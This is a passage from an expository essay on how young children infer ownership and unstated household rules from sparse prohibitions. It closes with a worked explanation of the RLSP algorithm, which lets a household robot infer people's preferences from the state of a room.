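An owner can also lift the prohibition, and a bystander then has no right to enforce it. *Young children understand and defend the entitlements of others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2013) tested whether three-year-olds understand this. An adult said that a polar bear puppet could play with a toy, then turned away to write something down. A mouse puppet pulled the toy out of the bear's reach and announced that the bear was not allowed to play with it. Other scenes used made-up games instead of toys. The toy or game belonged to the adult for half of the 52 children and to the mouse for the other half.

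When the adult owned the toy, 17 of 26 children took the bear's side at least once in eight scenes, for example by contradicting the mouse or handing the toy back. Only 7 of 26 did so when the mouse owned it, so the children weren't simply backing the adult.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds know an owner can authorise others and a non-owner cannot. But the scenes shown to the two groups of children differed in two ways, because the owner gave the permission in one group's scenes and made the objection in the other's. Children who kept quiet when the mouse took back its own toy may have been deferring to an owner who objected, without considering whether the adult's permission was valid. Some children did disagree with the adult as soon as she gave permission to use the mouse's things, before anybody had objected, but this was rare (an average of 0.35 times in eight scenes,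 against never when the things were her own).

Even so, the result bears on whether children follow a principle about owners or have only noticed who tends to give permission. In the experiments by Neary and colleagues, younger three-year-olds couldn't infer who owned an object from who refused permission to use it. The children here were barely older than three, but when they knew who owned an object, they could apparently tell whose decision about it counted. If Ben tells the visiting child she can use Ana's mug, she might realize that he can't give that permission, provided she already knows the mug is Ana's.

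A child may be less careful with someone's belongings while the owner is asleep. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* (Starmans and Friedman, 2023) cites a study in which five- and six-year-olds judged that a person who is asleep, tied up or in a coma no longer owns things. Perhaps the children think that someone who can't control an object can't own it. Adults would want a household robot to recognise that people still own their things while they sleep.

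### What parents tell children, and how often

To test whether children learn all this from very little, we have to know what adults say to them. Early studies relied on mothers' own accounts. Gralinski and Kopp (1993) asked mothers about their rules for children from 13 months to four years old. Smetana and colleagues also asked mothers why they had each rule. The mothers gave moral reasons for rules about how to treat people, but prudential reasons for rules about property, as they did for safety rules. A toddler who hears why she must leave the bookshelf alone may therefore learn more about what could go wrong than about who owns the books.

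In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) studied 26 families at home in the western United States. Observers filmed them for two and a half hours at a time, when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old, though a few families dropped out. An older sibling was always there. The observers logged every occasion on which the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or told the child it was bad. Excluding a few rarer kinds, there were 1,861 such occasions in 72 visits, or 10.3 an hour.

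If that rate held all day, a toddler would face more than a hundred prohibitions. Such talk continues for years. Child Trends' *Mothers' Social Regulatory Language to Young Children in Family Settings* (1994) reports that, in the British families studied, a quarter of what mothers said to their two-year-olds and their four- and five-year-olds was meant to regulate social conduct. The younger children heard more of it.

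Dahl sorted the occasions by what was at stake. The table gives the main results.

| | Hurting others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all occasions | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Child had already done it when the mother stepped in | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Mother's commands that were direct ("Put the phone down") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
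| Mother compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Mother's explanation mentioned ownership, where she gave one | 2% | 1% | 5% |

Mothers physically held their children back more often for hitting and biting than for making a mess, and they were about four times as likely to give in over a mess as over hitting or biting. Danger doesn't explain the difference, because the falls and burns that mothers were trying to prevent would on average have done more harm than the hitting. A child who keeps track of when her mother gives in could learn which rules are negotiable, as well as which acts are forbidden.

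The reason for a rule is much harder for the child to learn. Mothers explained themselves on only 41% of occasions. Typically, on 30% to 40% of occasions, even the adult observers, who could review the recordings, were still unsure why the mother had stepped in and had to telephone her to find out. For example, a mother might stop her child from opening a cabinet when the observer didn't know what was inside.

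Explanations such as "That's mommy's cup" were rare. Dahl's percentages imply roughly 25 in 180 hours of observation, or one every seven hours. The true rate is probably higher, because Dahl left out property disputes, which made up about 3% of all occasions and are where a mother would be most likely to mention an owner. But even one remark every seven hours adds up to several hundred a year. If these homes are typical, a three-year-old who defends a stranger's hat has faced tens of thousands of prohibitions and heard perhaps a thousand remarks about who owns what.

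Children hear "no" constantly but seldom hear that the reason is somebody's ownership, so they have to work out which prohibitions go together. They can use what happens around the prohibition to do this. Dahl describes an experiment in which preschoolers saw an adult forbid an unfamiliar action. If the action had hurt a puppet, they treated it as morally wrong. If it had only made a box produce a sound, they thought it broke a convention or no rule at all. Using somebody else's mug causes no visible pain and makes no noise, so a child who sees it forbidden would have to get the reason from somewhere else.

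Not all children grow up with a parent correcting them ten times an hour. Dahl's families were mostly well educated, and he cites an anthropologist who found that Inuit parents rarely corrected very young children explicitly. If those children came to respect other people's belongings just as early, that would be good evidence that explicit prohibitions matter less than their number suggests. Dahl's observations can't settle this, because he counted mothers' actions but didn't test what the children understood about property.

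### Knowing the rule and keeping it

Children often break rules they know. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* cites observations of family conflicts suggesting that children as young as 16 months can anticipate what their mothers will forbid. Yet in the homes Dahl studied, children between 14 and 24 months obeyed at once less than half the time when danger or mess was involved, and did no better as they got older. Mothers in the study by Smetana and colleagues, however, reported that compliance increased with age and was higher for rules about property, safety and treatment of other people than for other rules.

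A parent in the room can enforce a rule, so what a child does when the owner is away is a better test of respect for ownership. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues ran such a test in several societies in 2019 and, according to Smith-Flores and colleagues, found that children's behaviour towards absent owners' property differed between societies. This somewhat supports the view that children learn ownership rights as local conventions.

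The difference is hard to interpret. Children who take an absent owner's things may not believe in the rule, may believe in it and take them anyway, or may have a different rule. Brothers and sisters share their clothes among the Kikuyu families in Kanngiesser's earlier work, and where people share like this, picking up something a relative has left lying about may not be an offence. A child raised that way could use Ana's mug without thinking it was wrong.

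Kanngiesser and colleagues also compared children with great apes, in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* (2020). Pairs of apes or children had access to the same food, and the researchers tested whether one would leave the other's share alone when their partner couldn't immediately reach it. The apes often took everything, while the children generally respected their partner's claim and talked unprompted about whose food was whose.

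Many animals avoid fighting over something that another animal is holding. The apes, however, did not leave food alone when nobody could defend it. Ana's mug is also undefended whenever she goes out, as is nearly everything a robot will handle while the owners are at work.

### What children might start with

Psychologists disagree about how much children have to learn about ownership. If ownership is a set of conventions, like traffic rules, children should begin with no expectations and learn the rules gradually from others. Friedman argues against this view in *Property Values*. In one story he describes, a girl is using a boy's crayon to make a card, and he wants it back. Children aged three to seven mostly gave the crayon to the boy, while many adults let the girl keep it. Friedman suggests that if children had learned the importance of ownership from adults, they should not give it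 more weight than adults do.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a learner who has picked up a simple rule but not yet its exceptions will also apply the rule too strictly. Children old enough to judge the crayon story have also had years of prohibitions at home.

Nancekivell, Friedman and Susan Gelman proposed in 2019 that people have a naive theory of ownership, an everyday framework that they develop early, revise with experience and use to explain and predict what happens to owned things. Its central idea is an invisible connection between an owner and an object. A child with this idea can predict that Ana will be upset if her mug disappears, and that Ben will reach for his own mug even if he likes hers better. The connection doesn't depend on how the owner feels about the object, and children understand that people can own things they dislike.

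Some of the best evidence for a theory of this kind is that children apply ownership in ways adults are unlikely to have taught them. Starmans and Friedman asked 62 children aged four to seven whether parents own their children. The children said yes 86% of the time, but only 28% of the time when asked whether teachers own their pupils. Starmans and Friedman think the children reasoned from control: owners decide what happens to their property, and parents decide what happens to their children. Another 21 children were excluded for saying yes to every warm-up question, but the pattern held when they were included.

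The anthropologist Pascal Boyer objects that a naive theory takes for granted the notions of possession and ownership that need explaining. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2022), he proposes a simpler model with two evolved systems, neither of them specific to property. One handles competition over resources, which humans share with many other species. The other handles cooperation for mutual benefit, as in sharing and trade. Together they respond to cues in a situation and produce intuitions such as "this is hers" without relying on a theory of ownership. The experiment with apes fits this model fairly well, if apes have the competitive system but too little of the cooperative one to leave an undefended share alone.

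Boyer's two systems less obviously explain why a five-year-old would say that a man owns gold he doesn't know is buried under his lawn, or that a mother owns her son, since neither case involves a rival for the thing or a bargain over it. Boyer's defenders could reply that these are odd questions, to which children give whatever answer the nearest cue suggests, and that everyday intuitions about mugs and toys are what an evolved system should explain. The Kikuyu children are a problem for the naive theory, because they did not treat first possession as a reason for ownership until they were eight or nine. The theory's proponents can accommodate this because they allow experience to revise the theory, but that makes it harder to say what children everywhere begin with.

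Smith-Flores and colleagues favour another view, in which children use their ordinary understanding of what people gain and lose, and assume that the benefits of an object are reserved for its owner. This explains why children accept repairs and object more to theft than to touching. The combed doll is harder to explain this way, because the girl lost nothing unless her disapproval itself counts as a loss.

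These accounts suggest different ways to build a machine that starts without a child's expectations. If ownership is mostly convention, the machine needs only enough correction, though Dahl's observations in homes suggest that may mean ten corrections an hour for years. On Boyer's account, children's intuitions about ownership come partly from a lifetime of wanting things and needing other people's cooperation. A robot that owns nothing has no such wants or needs, so its designers would have to build in the intuitions directly, for example as a default that whatever somebody has made, stored or been using belongs to that person.

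If the naive theory is right, robots still need a way to represent ownership separately from where an object is, who is using it and who likes it. A robot with that representation, and some knowledge of what owners may forbid, could hear once that the mug is Ana's and conclude that Ben should ask before borrowing it, that only Ana may give it away, and that it is still hers when it turns up in Ben's bedroom. Without that representation, the robot would need a separate correction for each.

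## What do children conclude when no rule covers the case?

Suppose Ana tells the visiting four-year-old not to touch Ana's desk or go into Ben's room. The child then looks at the balcony, which neither rule mentions. Ana and Ben share it, so working out who owns it won't tell the child whether a visitor may go out there.

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) use the term "underdetermination problem" for the fact that the rules people teach a learner never settle every new case. Ana can hardly list a rule for each one. General rules cover more cases, but the child then has to work out where each one applies.

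### Two ways to fill the gap

A closure principle is an assumption about whether actions that no known rule mentions are allowed. Under natural liberty, anything the rules don't forbid is permitted, so the child may go out on the balcony, while under residual prohibition, anything they don't permit is forbidden, so she has to stay inside. Both principles are consistent with Ana's two rules, so the child can't choose between them by logic alone.

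When no rule covers a case, a child who wants to follow the rules can't settle it by picking at random, because she needs to know which option follows them. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, contrast her position with that of the donkey in the old philosophical puzzle, which can't decide between two piles of hay. The donkey should just pick one, because either is better than starving.

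She can do better by asking why Ana chose these rules. Suppose a teacher knows all the rules and wants to convey them as briefly as possible. In a flat where 3 of 50 things are off limits, the teacher will name those three rather than list the 47 that are allowed. In a museum where visitors may handle 3 of 50 exhibits, the teacher will name the three they can pick up. So a learner who hears prohibitions can infer that everything else is allowed, and one who hears permissions can infer that everything else is off limits. The learner is assuming that a knowledgeable teacher picked the examples because they were informative, which psychologists call pedagogical sampling.

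The inference is only as reliable as that assumption. If Ana mentioned the desk because the child was walking towards it, her silence about the balcony means very little.

### What adults infer

The philosophers Gaus and Nichols taught adults small sets of made-up rules and then asked about an action that the rules left out. In their first experiment, with 114 participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that anything not forbidden was allowed (natural liberty). People who had learned permissions were expected to infer that anything not permitted was forbidden (residual prohibition), but their answers did not differ reliably from chance. A second experiment with 49 people had the same result.

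The two groups were much further apart in a later experiment with 93 people. A third group learned rules of both kinds, and their answers were much closer to those of people who had learned only prohibitions. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) found the same bias towards liberty when people learned one prohibition and one permission. Some participants explained their answers as pedagogical sampling predicts. One assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule" about it.

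The barn comes from a story that these researchers have used repeatedly, in which mice follow a rule book on a farm with four barns (red, blue, yellow and green). Stegall and colleagues gave the story to 80 adults. Half read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions, so this time both inferences were strong.

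These inferences may have been strong partly because the story states that the rule book "has only two rules". If the only two rules are permissions, they would be pointless unless the other barns were off limits. Hosts don't tell guests that they have heard all the rules, and a guest who suspects there are more should be less confident in either inference.

Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to infer that an action was allowed when it might do harm. This caution is sensible, and it would protect the vase in Ana's living room. But a newcomer who assumed natural liberty except where an action might do harm would still drink from Ana's mug and look around Ben's bedroom.

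Adults can make this mistake too. Gaus and Nichols recall a one-day cricket match between Australia and New Zealand in February 1981. New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie, which meant hitting it over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, prevented this by telling his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground. Officials held that the rules permitted it, but the uproar eventually involved the Australian prime minister. Chappell had applied natural liberty to the written rules, but nearly everyone watching thought he had broken an unwritten one.

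### Where children differ

Stegall and colleagues also told a simpler version of the mouse story to 103 children aged four to six. The children heard that it was "okay" or "not okay" for mice to go into the red and yellow barns, or that mice "have to" go into them. They then said whether it was okay for Marky to go into the green barn. The table compares their answers with those of the adults, including another 40 who read that mice must visit the two barns.

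| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' average rating of the green barn (6 = permissible) | Children who said the green barn was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may go in | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not go in | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice have to go in | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

At first sight, when no rule covers a case, children draw the same conclusions as adults from permissions and prohibitions, and differ only over obligations, from which Stegall and colleagues say the two groups make opposite inferences. Adults thought that a mouse who had done its duty was free to go elsewhere, while children thought it should do only what it had to.

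The contrast is probably less sharp than that. The adults' average of 4.02 was not reliably above the midpoint of the scale, and their ratings were so spread out that most people must have answered near one end or the other. This looks like a split of about six to four in favour of the green barn. Adults agreed more clearly that the green barn was not forbidden. Stegall and colleagues suggest that American adults, who tend to value personal choice, may be unusually ready to think they are free once they have met their obligations. The researchers expect adults in cultures with stricter norms to infer more restrictions, but they haven't tested this.

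When children heard prohibitions, the older ones were also more likely than the younger ones to say that the green barn was okay. The same researchers studied this again in *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (*Cognitive Science*, 2026), with 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six. Children who heard explicit prohibitions remained restrictive about the new case until they were five. The conference paper had described its data collection as unfinished, with a target of 120 children, so the two samples probably overlap and the second result is not an independent replication.

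A year or so of age could change what the child in Ana's flat concludes. After hearing that the desk and Ben's room are off limits, a six-year-old would probably think she was allowed on the balcony, while a four-year-old might well decide she wasn't.

It is doubtful that the youngest children were reasoning about the teacher at all. After hearing permissions, four-year-olds inferred, as adults do, that anything unmentioned was prohibited, but they also tended to say this after hearing prohibitions. A child who simply answers "not okay" about anything nobody has mentioned would give the same answers without considering why the older mice taught these rules. The children weren't just repeating what they had last heard, because they would then have said "okay" after two permissions. The better evidence for pedagogical sampling comes from the older children, whose answers changed with the kind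 of rule they heard. Even that isn't conclusive, since Stegall and colleagues didn't vary whether the teacher was knowledgeable or trying to be helpful.

The younger children's caution may have several causes. Stegall and colleagues note that young children enforce norms strictly and tend to confuse what people shouldn't do with what they can't do. Children who have heard "no" at home several times an hour for most of their lives may also expect to hear it again.

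Few learners of any age inferred that Marky, a mouse, had to visit the green barn. A possible exception is the group of 35 children who heard prohibitions, 13 of whom said he did. Perhaps they thought that he had to go somewhere and the other two barns were closed to him.

### How far a prohibition extends

So far the learner has known exactly what each rule covers, because a green barn is clearly not a red one. Prohibitions in a home are vaguer. Suppose that during the visit Ana tells the child not to touch the mug, then a notebook, then a lamp, all on Ana's desk. The child could conclude that the desk is off limits or that everything in the flat is, since both conclusions fit all three prohibitions.

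The size principle gives a reason to prefer the narrower rule. It assumes that the teacher draws her examples at random from the things the rule covers. If the rule covers the 5 things on the desk, each has a 1 in 5 chance of being the next example, compared with 1 in 50 if the rule covers all 50 things in the flat. In general, the probability of a particular series of *n* examples under a rule that covers *N* things is (1/*N*)^*n*.

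Under the desk rule, the probability of the three examples is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. Under the rule that covers the whole flat, it is (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The three prohibitions are therefore 1,000 times as probable under the desk rule. One prohibition would have been only 10 times as probable, and two 100 times. Intuitively, if everything in the flat were off limits, it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to come from one desk.

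The child's prior beliefs still matter. A cautious four-year-old might start out thinking a ban on everything is 20 times as likely as a ban on the desk. After three examples, she should favour the desk ban by 50 to 1. A few prohibitions can also lead to natural liberty this way, because the more tightly the examples cluster, the stronger the evidence that everything outside the cluster is allowed.

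But the calculation depends on where the examples came from. Suppose Ana didn't choose the examples, and only said "no" when the child reached for something off limits. The child reached for three things on the desk because she was standing there. Ana would have said "no" all three times whether the rule covered only the desk or everything. The evidence therefore fits both rules equally well, and the 1,000 to 1 advantage disappears.

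Much of what children hear at home is of this second kind, because parents mostly say "no" to whatever a child is doing or about to do. A child who treated those prohibitions as carefully chosen examples would be far too confident that the rules were narrow.

The child can still learn from the times when nobody objects. Suppose Ana notices only half of what the child touches, and she says nothing while the child handles six things away from the desk. If everything were off limits, the chance of six silences would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. If only the desk were off limits, Ana would have had no reason to object, so her silence favours the desk rule by 64 to 1. If Ana was in the kitchen the whole time, though, her silence isn't evidence for either rule.

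The size principle can also lead a learner to the wrong rule. Suppose the real rule is not to touch Ana's belongings, and she has 20 in the flat, including everything on the desk. Three well-chosen examples that all happen to lie on the desk favour the desk rule over the real one by 64 to 1. The child would then leave the desk alone but try on Ana's hat in the hall. To avoid this mistake, the child would have to start out thinking that rules about a person's belongings are far more common than rules about a piece of furniture. Children who know as much about ownership as most four-year-olds may well think so.

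The principle also gives the child little help in working out who must follow a rule. Ana, Ben, the child and the robot are the four possible users of the mug in the flat. Suppose the child hears somebody tell off three of them, one after another, for using it, and none of the three is Ana. The probability of this series is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, if the rule binds only the three non-owners, and (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, if it binds all four. That favours the correct rule by only about 2.4 to 1, because leaving out one member of a small household barely changes the size of the group. The child would learn more from seeing Ana drink from the mug without anyone objecting than from all three tellings-off.

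People seem to reason about the scope of rules in roughly this way. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, cited by Stegall and colleagues, found that adults can infer from a few violations whether a norm applies broadly or narrowly. They also found that children do the same from statistical evidence by age seven, which is three years older than the child visiting Ana.

### Inferring rules that don't exist

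Some children infer a rule where there was none, which goes further than reading an existing rule too broadly. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, showed 64 three-year-olds a man doing odd things with odd objects. In one task, he used a suction head to push a small block across a styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. The child then had a turn. Finally, a puppet got the block into the gutter by tilting the board, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected.

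The man never said there was a right way to do it. With half the children, he acted as if he knew the objects well, and with the other half he seemed puzzled by them and made something up. Children protested in an average of 2.47 out of four tasks when he had seemed knowledgeable, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. It made no difference whether he had called the child by name and shown her the action or had sat at another table, apparently paying her no attention.

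Among children who copied the man fully, protest was more common when he had seemed familiar with the objects (70% of tasks against 42%), which suggests they weren't just defending their own way of playing. They appear to have taken his confidence as a sign that his way was how people do it. Such confidence could also be a useful cue in a home. When Ana takes off her shoes at the door without hesitation, a visitor can reasonably suspect that everyone there is supposed to.

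The protests after the improvised actions were harder to explain. The warm-up games had included a puppet making mistakes, and the researchers thought this might have led the children to watch for more mistakes. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) studied the question with a better comparison, in which the adult did the same thing by accident.

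Two experiments each tested 48 three-year-olds. In the first, a woman took unfamiliar objects out of her own bag. In the second, she reached into a bin bag and, laughing in surprise, pulled out rubbish such as a damaged snail shell, a piece of bark and some crumpled sandwich paper. She demonstrated an action to some children, while others saw her do it deliberately at another table or by accident, with an "Oops!" A puppet then achieved much the same result in another way. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children protested.

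| How the woman performed the action | Objects from her bag | Rubbish from a bin bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, showing the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, at another table | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

All the children had a similar warm-up, so a general readiness to correct the puppet can't explain why their responses to deliberate and accidental actions differed. Some three-year-olds evidently concluded from a stranger's single pointless action with rubbish that Max was doing it wrong. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity".

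However, the children protested an average of only 0.81 times out of four. They let about four-fifths of the puppet's deviations pass, even though the researchers had excluded the few children who wouldn't correct or help the puppet in the warm-up. Shyness may have kept the rate down, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest. Still, the results show only that a single deliberate action is sometimes enough for children to infer a norm, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

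Children also enforce rules they made up themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it differently. The children protested about as often whether they had invented and played the game alone or with others. In a second study, 64 three-year-olds also protested, though less often. It made no apparent difference whether the instructions mentioned a game with rules or just a way to play.

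Perhaps none of these children had a norm in mind. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a child who expected the familiar action, and the warm feeling that went with it, may simply find the puppet's unfamiliar action unpleasant. She protests to get the familiar action back, and uses "no" and "must" because she has learned that these "pushy words" change what other people do. On this view, it would be odd for children to infer a social rule after seeing one person do something once, with no sign that anyone else does it or approves of it.

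This explanation fits the children who protested over their own inventions fairly well, since a child is very familiar with what she has just done herself. It fits the children who saw accidents less easily. They had watched the same movement, so it should have been about as familiar, yet they rarely objected when Max did something else. Defenders of the familiarity account could answer that an accident doesn't lead a child to expect approval, and that a confident adult leads her to expect more approval than a puzzled one does. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes making the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar, which would test the account more fairly than any of these experiments did.

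The people who live with the child will see similar behavior under either explanation. A child who has watched Ana water the plants with the blue jug may tell Ben off for using the green one, whether she believes there is a rule about jugs or is only upset by the change.

### Too many rules or too few

Whether it's worth inferring extra rules depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a child loses 1 unit of fun if she stays off a balcony she could have used, and causes everyone 20 units of trouble if she goes out when she shouldn't. She should then stay inside whenever the chance that the balcony is off limits exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. A cautious default therefore makes sense for a small child near a high railing, but much less sense for one choosing a crayon.

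Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty for whole societies. They argue that a morality that permits whatever it doesn't forbid makes an open, changing society better at exploring the new circumstances that keep arising, because people would try far fewer things if they had to find a permission for everything new. This is a good argument about societies, where many people can benefit from one person's experiment. It is weaker in somebody else's home, where the visitor enjoys the experiment but the host suffers the consequences if it goes wrong.

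Schmidt and colleagues suggest that over-inference helps to explain how groups pass on their customs and maintain order. A child who waits for proof that something is a rule will break many real rules in the meantime, and adults may not think to tell her about the ones they find obvious. But a child who over-infers also mistakes a household's habits and accidents for rules, and may annoy people by insisting on them.

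The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a learner finds out about them. Someone who wrongly assumes that an action is allowed will sooner or later do it in front of a person who minds. A robot that allows itself whatever nobody has forbidden would learn this way, and its owner would have to put up with the mistakes. Someone who wrongly assumes that an action is forbidden avoids it, so nobody has reason to correct her. Children who enforce their imaginary rules out loud are more likely to be corrected. The three-year-old who tells Ben that he is using the wrong jug will probably hear that any jug will do, but if she quietly stays off the balcony all afternoon, she may go home still thinking that it was forbidden.

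## How can a machine infer preferences from the state of a home?

The robot could avoid some of these mistakes by working out what Ana and Ben care about before they have to object. On its first day in the flat, it has heard only one instruction and hasn't watched anyone, but it can see the living room. The vase there is still intact after years of people walking through the room every day, which suggests that they have been careful not to break it.

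Shah and colleagues built a method of learning people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. By the time a robot arrives, the people in a home have spent a long time getting it into a condition they like, or at least not ruining it. Its condition is therefore evidence of what they want, and they don't have to do anything extra to provide it.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the reasoning with the example of a clean floor. If people wanted the floor dirty, they would have made it dirty, and if they didn't care, they would eventually have dirtied it by walking across it in dirty shoes. So a clean floor suggests that somebody wants it clean. Dust on a vase is much less informative, since vases gather dust whatever their owners want. The robot learns most from conditions that probably wouldn't have arisen or lasted without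 someone's effort.

People seem to reason this way too. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes a visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor will be careful around it, even if he has never seen one before, because somebody obviously put a lot of work into it.

The idea also explains why "leave everything alone" is an appealing rule for a robot. If people have already arranged a room to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse. But a robot that knew which features of the room they cared about could change the others, which the rule forbids.

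### From the room back to a reward

An algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) turns this idea into a calculation. Suppose for now that Ana lives alone. RLSP assumes that she acted in the flat for *T* steps, each a small action such as moving one square, and that the robot arrived right after the last one. *T* is called the horizon. The robot is given the effects of every action, including that walking into a vase breaks it and that nothing mends it, but it isn't given Ana's reward function.

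The designers describe each state *s* of the flat by a short list of features, such as the number of broken vases or whether Ana is standing on a carpet. RLSP assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of these features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the features, and the robot has to find the weights θ. A negative weight on broken vases means Ana dislikes them, and a weight of zero on carpets means she doesn't care whether she walks on them.

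The robot also needs a model of how Ana acts on her preferences. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell originally proposed looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. RLSP instead uses the later, noisily rational model, which allows for human error. Ana might take any action, but she is exponentially more likely to take a better one:

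P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action *b* open to her

Q(s, a) measures how well things will go for Ana if she takes action *a* in state *s* and then keeps acting in the same noisy way. It equals the reward in *s* plus the average value of the state she reaches next, and the value of a state is ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)). The robot can therefore calculate every Q by starting at the last step and working backwards. An action with a Q that is 1 unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that is 3 units higher is about 20 times as likely. Engineers still learn a close relative of this model, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents.

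With that model, the robot can calculate how probable any particular past is. A past, written τ, is a complete sequence of states and actions up to the robot's arrival. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Ana chose the action and the probability that the action led to the next state:

p(τ | θ) = p(start) × Π P(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action)

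If the robot had a film of Ana's last month in the flat, it could look for the weights that make the film most probable, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But it has only the last frame, the state s₀ that it finds on arrival. So RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), where the sum runs over every τ that ends in s₀

The best weights are the ones that make this sum largest. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the same evidence more directly, as if Ana had chosen the state of her flat from all the states it could have been in. Each state then represents all the pasts that end in it, weighted equally.

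To find the best weights, RLSP begins with a guess and improves it in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the room becomes more probable:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

RLSP calculates how the weights would have to change to make each possible past more probable. It then averages these changes, counting more heavily those from pasts that are more probable given the room and the current weights.

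For a single past in a world without chance events, the change in the weights equals the features that occur along that past minus the features that a simulated Ana would produce on average if she started in the same place with the current weights. If the simulated Ana breaks more vases than the real one could have broken, the weight on broken vases goes down. In a world with chance events, another term corrects for luck, because Ana didn't know how things would turn out when she chose.

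With five possible actions and a horizon of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions, too many to list one by one. But many of these sequences pass through the same state at the same step, so RLSP can merge them there and keep one running total for each state. This makes the calculation exact and fast, as long as the states are few enough to list.

### How much one intact vase is worth

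Suppose Ana crosses the living room once, and the vase stands directly between her and the door. Walking around it takes 1 more unit of effort than walking through it. The robot considers two possibilities, that Ana doesn't mind breaking the vase at all and that she minds it as much as 4 units of effort.

If she doesn't care, walking through is better by 1 unit, and the probability that she walks around is 1/(1 + e¹), or 0.27. If she does care, a penalty of 4 units makes walking through worse by 3, and the probability that she walks around is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. After seeing her walk around, a robot that started with even odds should put the probability that she cares at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 0.78.

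An intact vase after one trip is fairly weak evidence, but each further trip that leaves it intact multiplies the odds by about 3.5, if Ana makes a fresh decision each time.

| Trips past the vase | Chance it is intact if breaking it costs 0 | Chance it is intact if breaking it costs 4 | Robot's belief that Ana cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
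| 3 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.998 |

A broken vase would have changed the robot's belief more, and in the opposite direction. If the robot had found one after a single trip, its belief that Ana cares would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.06, even though she may only have stumbled.

The number of routes also matters, because RLSP adds up all the possible pasts. Suppose there are two equally long ways around the vase, one over a carpet and one over bare boards. If Ana doesn't care about the vase, she has a 42% chance of missing it anyway, because more of the routes avoid it. One trip that leaves the vase intact therefore raises the robot's belief that she cares to only 0.70. The room looks the same whichever way around she went, so the robot learns nothing about whether she likes walking on carpets.

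RLSP can settle on any penalty for breaking the vase, not just one of two fixed values. Because the real Ana left the vase intact, the gradient towards a higher penalty equals the chance that the simulated Ana breaks it. That chance falls from 0.73 when the guessed penalty is 0 to 0.05 when it is 4, so the gradient weakens as the guess rises.

A higher penalty for breaking the vase always makes an intact vase a little more probable, so on this evidence alone the estimated penalty would grow forever. Shah and colleagues add a prior, a bell curve centred on zero, which keeps the weights close to zero. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated penalty settles at about 0.6 after one trip and 1.7 after five.

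### Adding Ana's instruction

The robot can't simply act on the reward it has inferred. RLSP looks for a reward function under which Ana would have ended up with exactly this room, so the inferred reward will probably be highest if the room stays as it is, and the robot will do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward for the task:

θ(final) = θ(inferred) + λ θ(task)

λ sets how much the task counts. Suppose λ is 1, and the robot, like Ana, would save 1 unit by going through the vase. After Ana makes one trip, the robot estimates the penalty for breaking the vase at 0.6, so it goes through. After two trips the estimate is exactly 1, equal to the saving, and from the third trip on, the robot goes around. If the designers set λ to 2, Ana has to pass the vase safely eight times before the robot will go around it.

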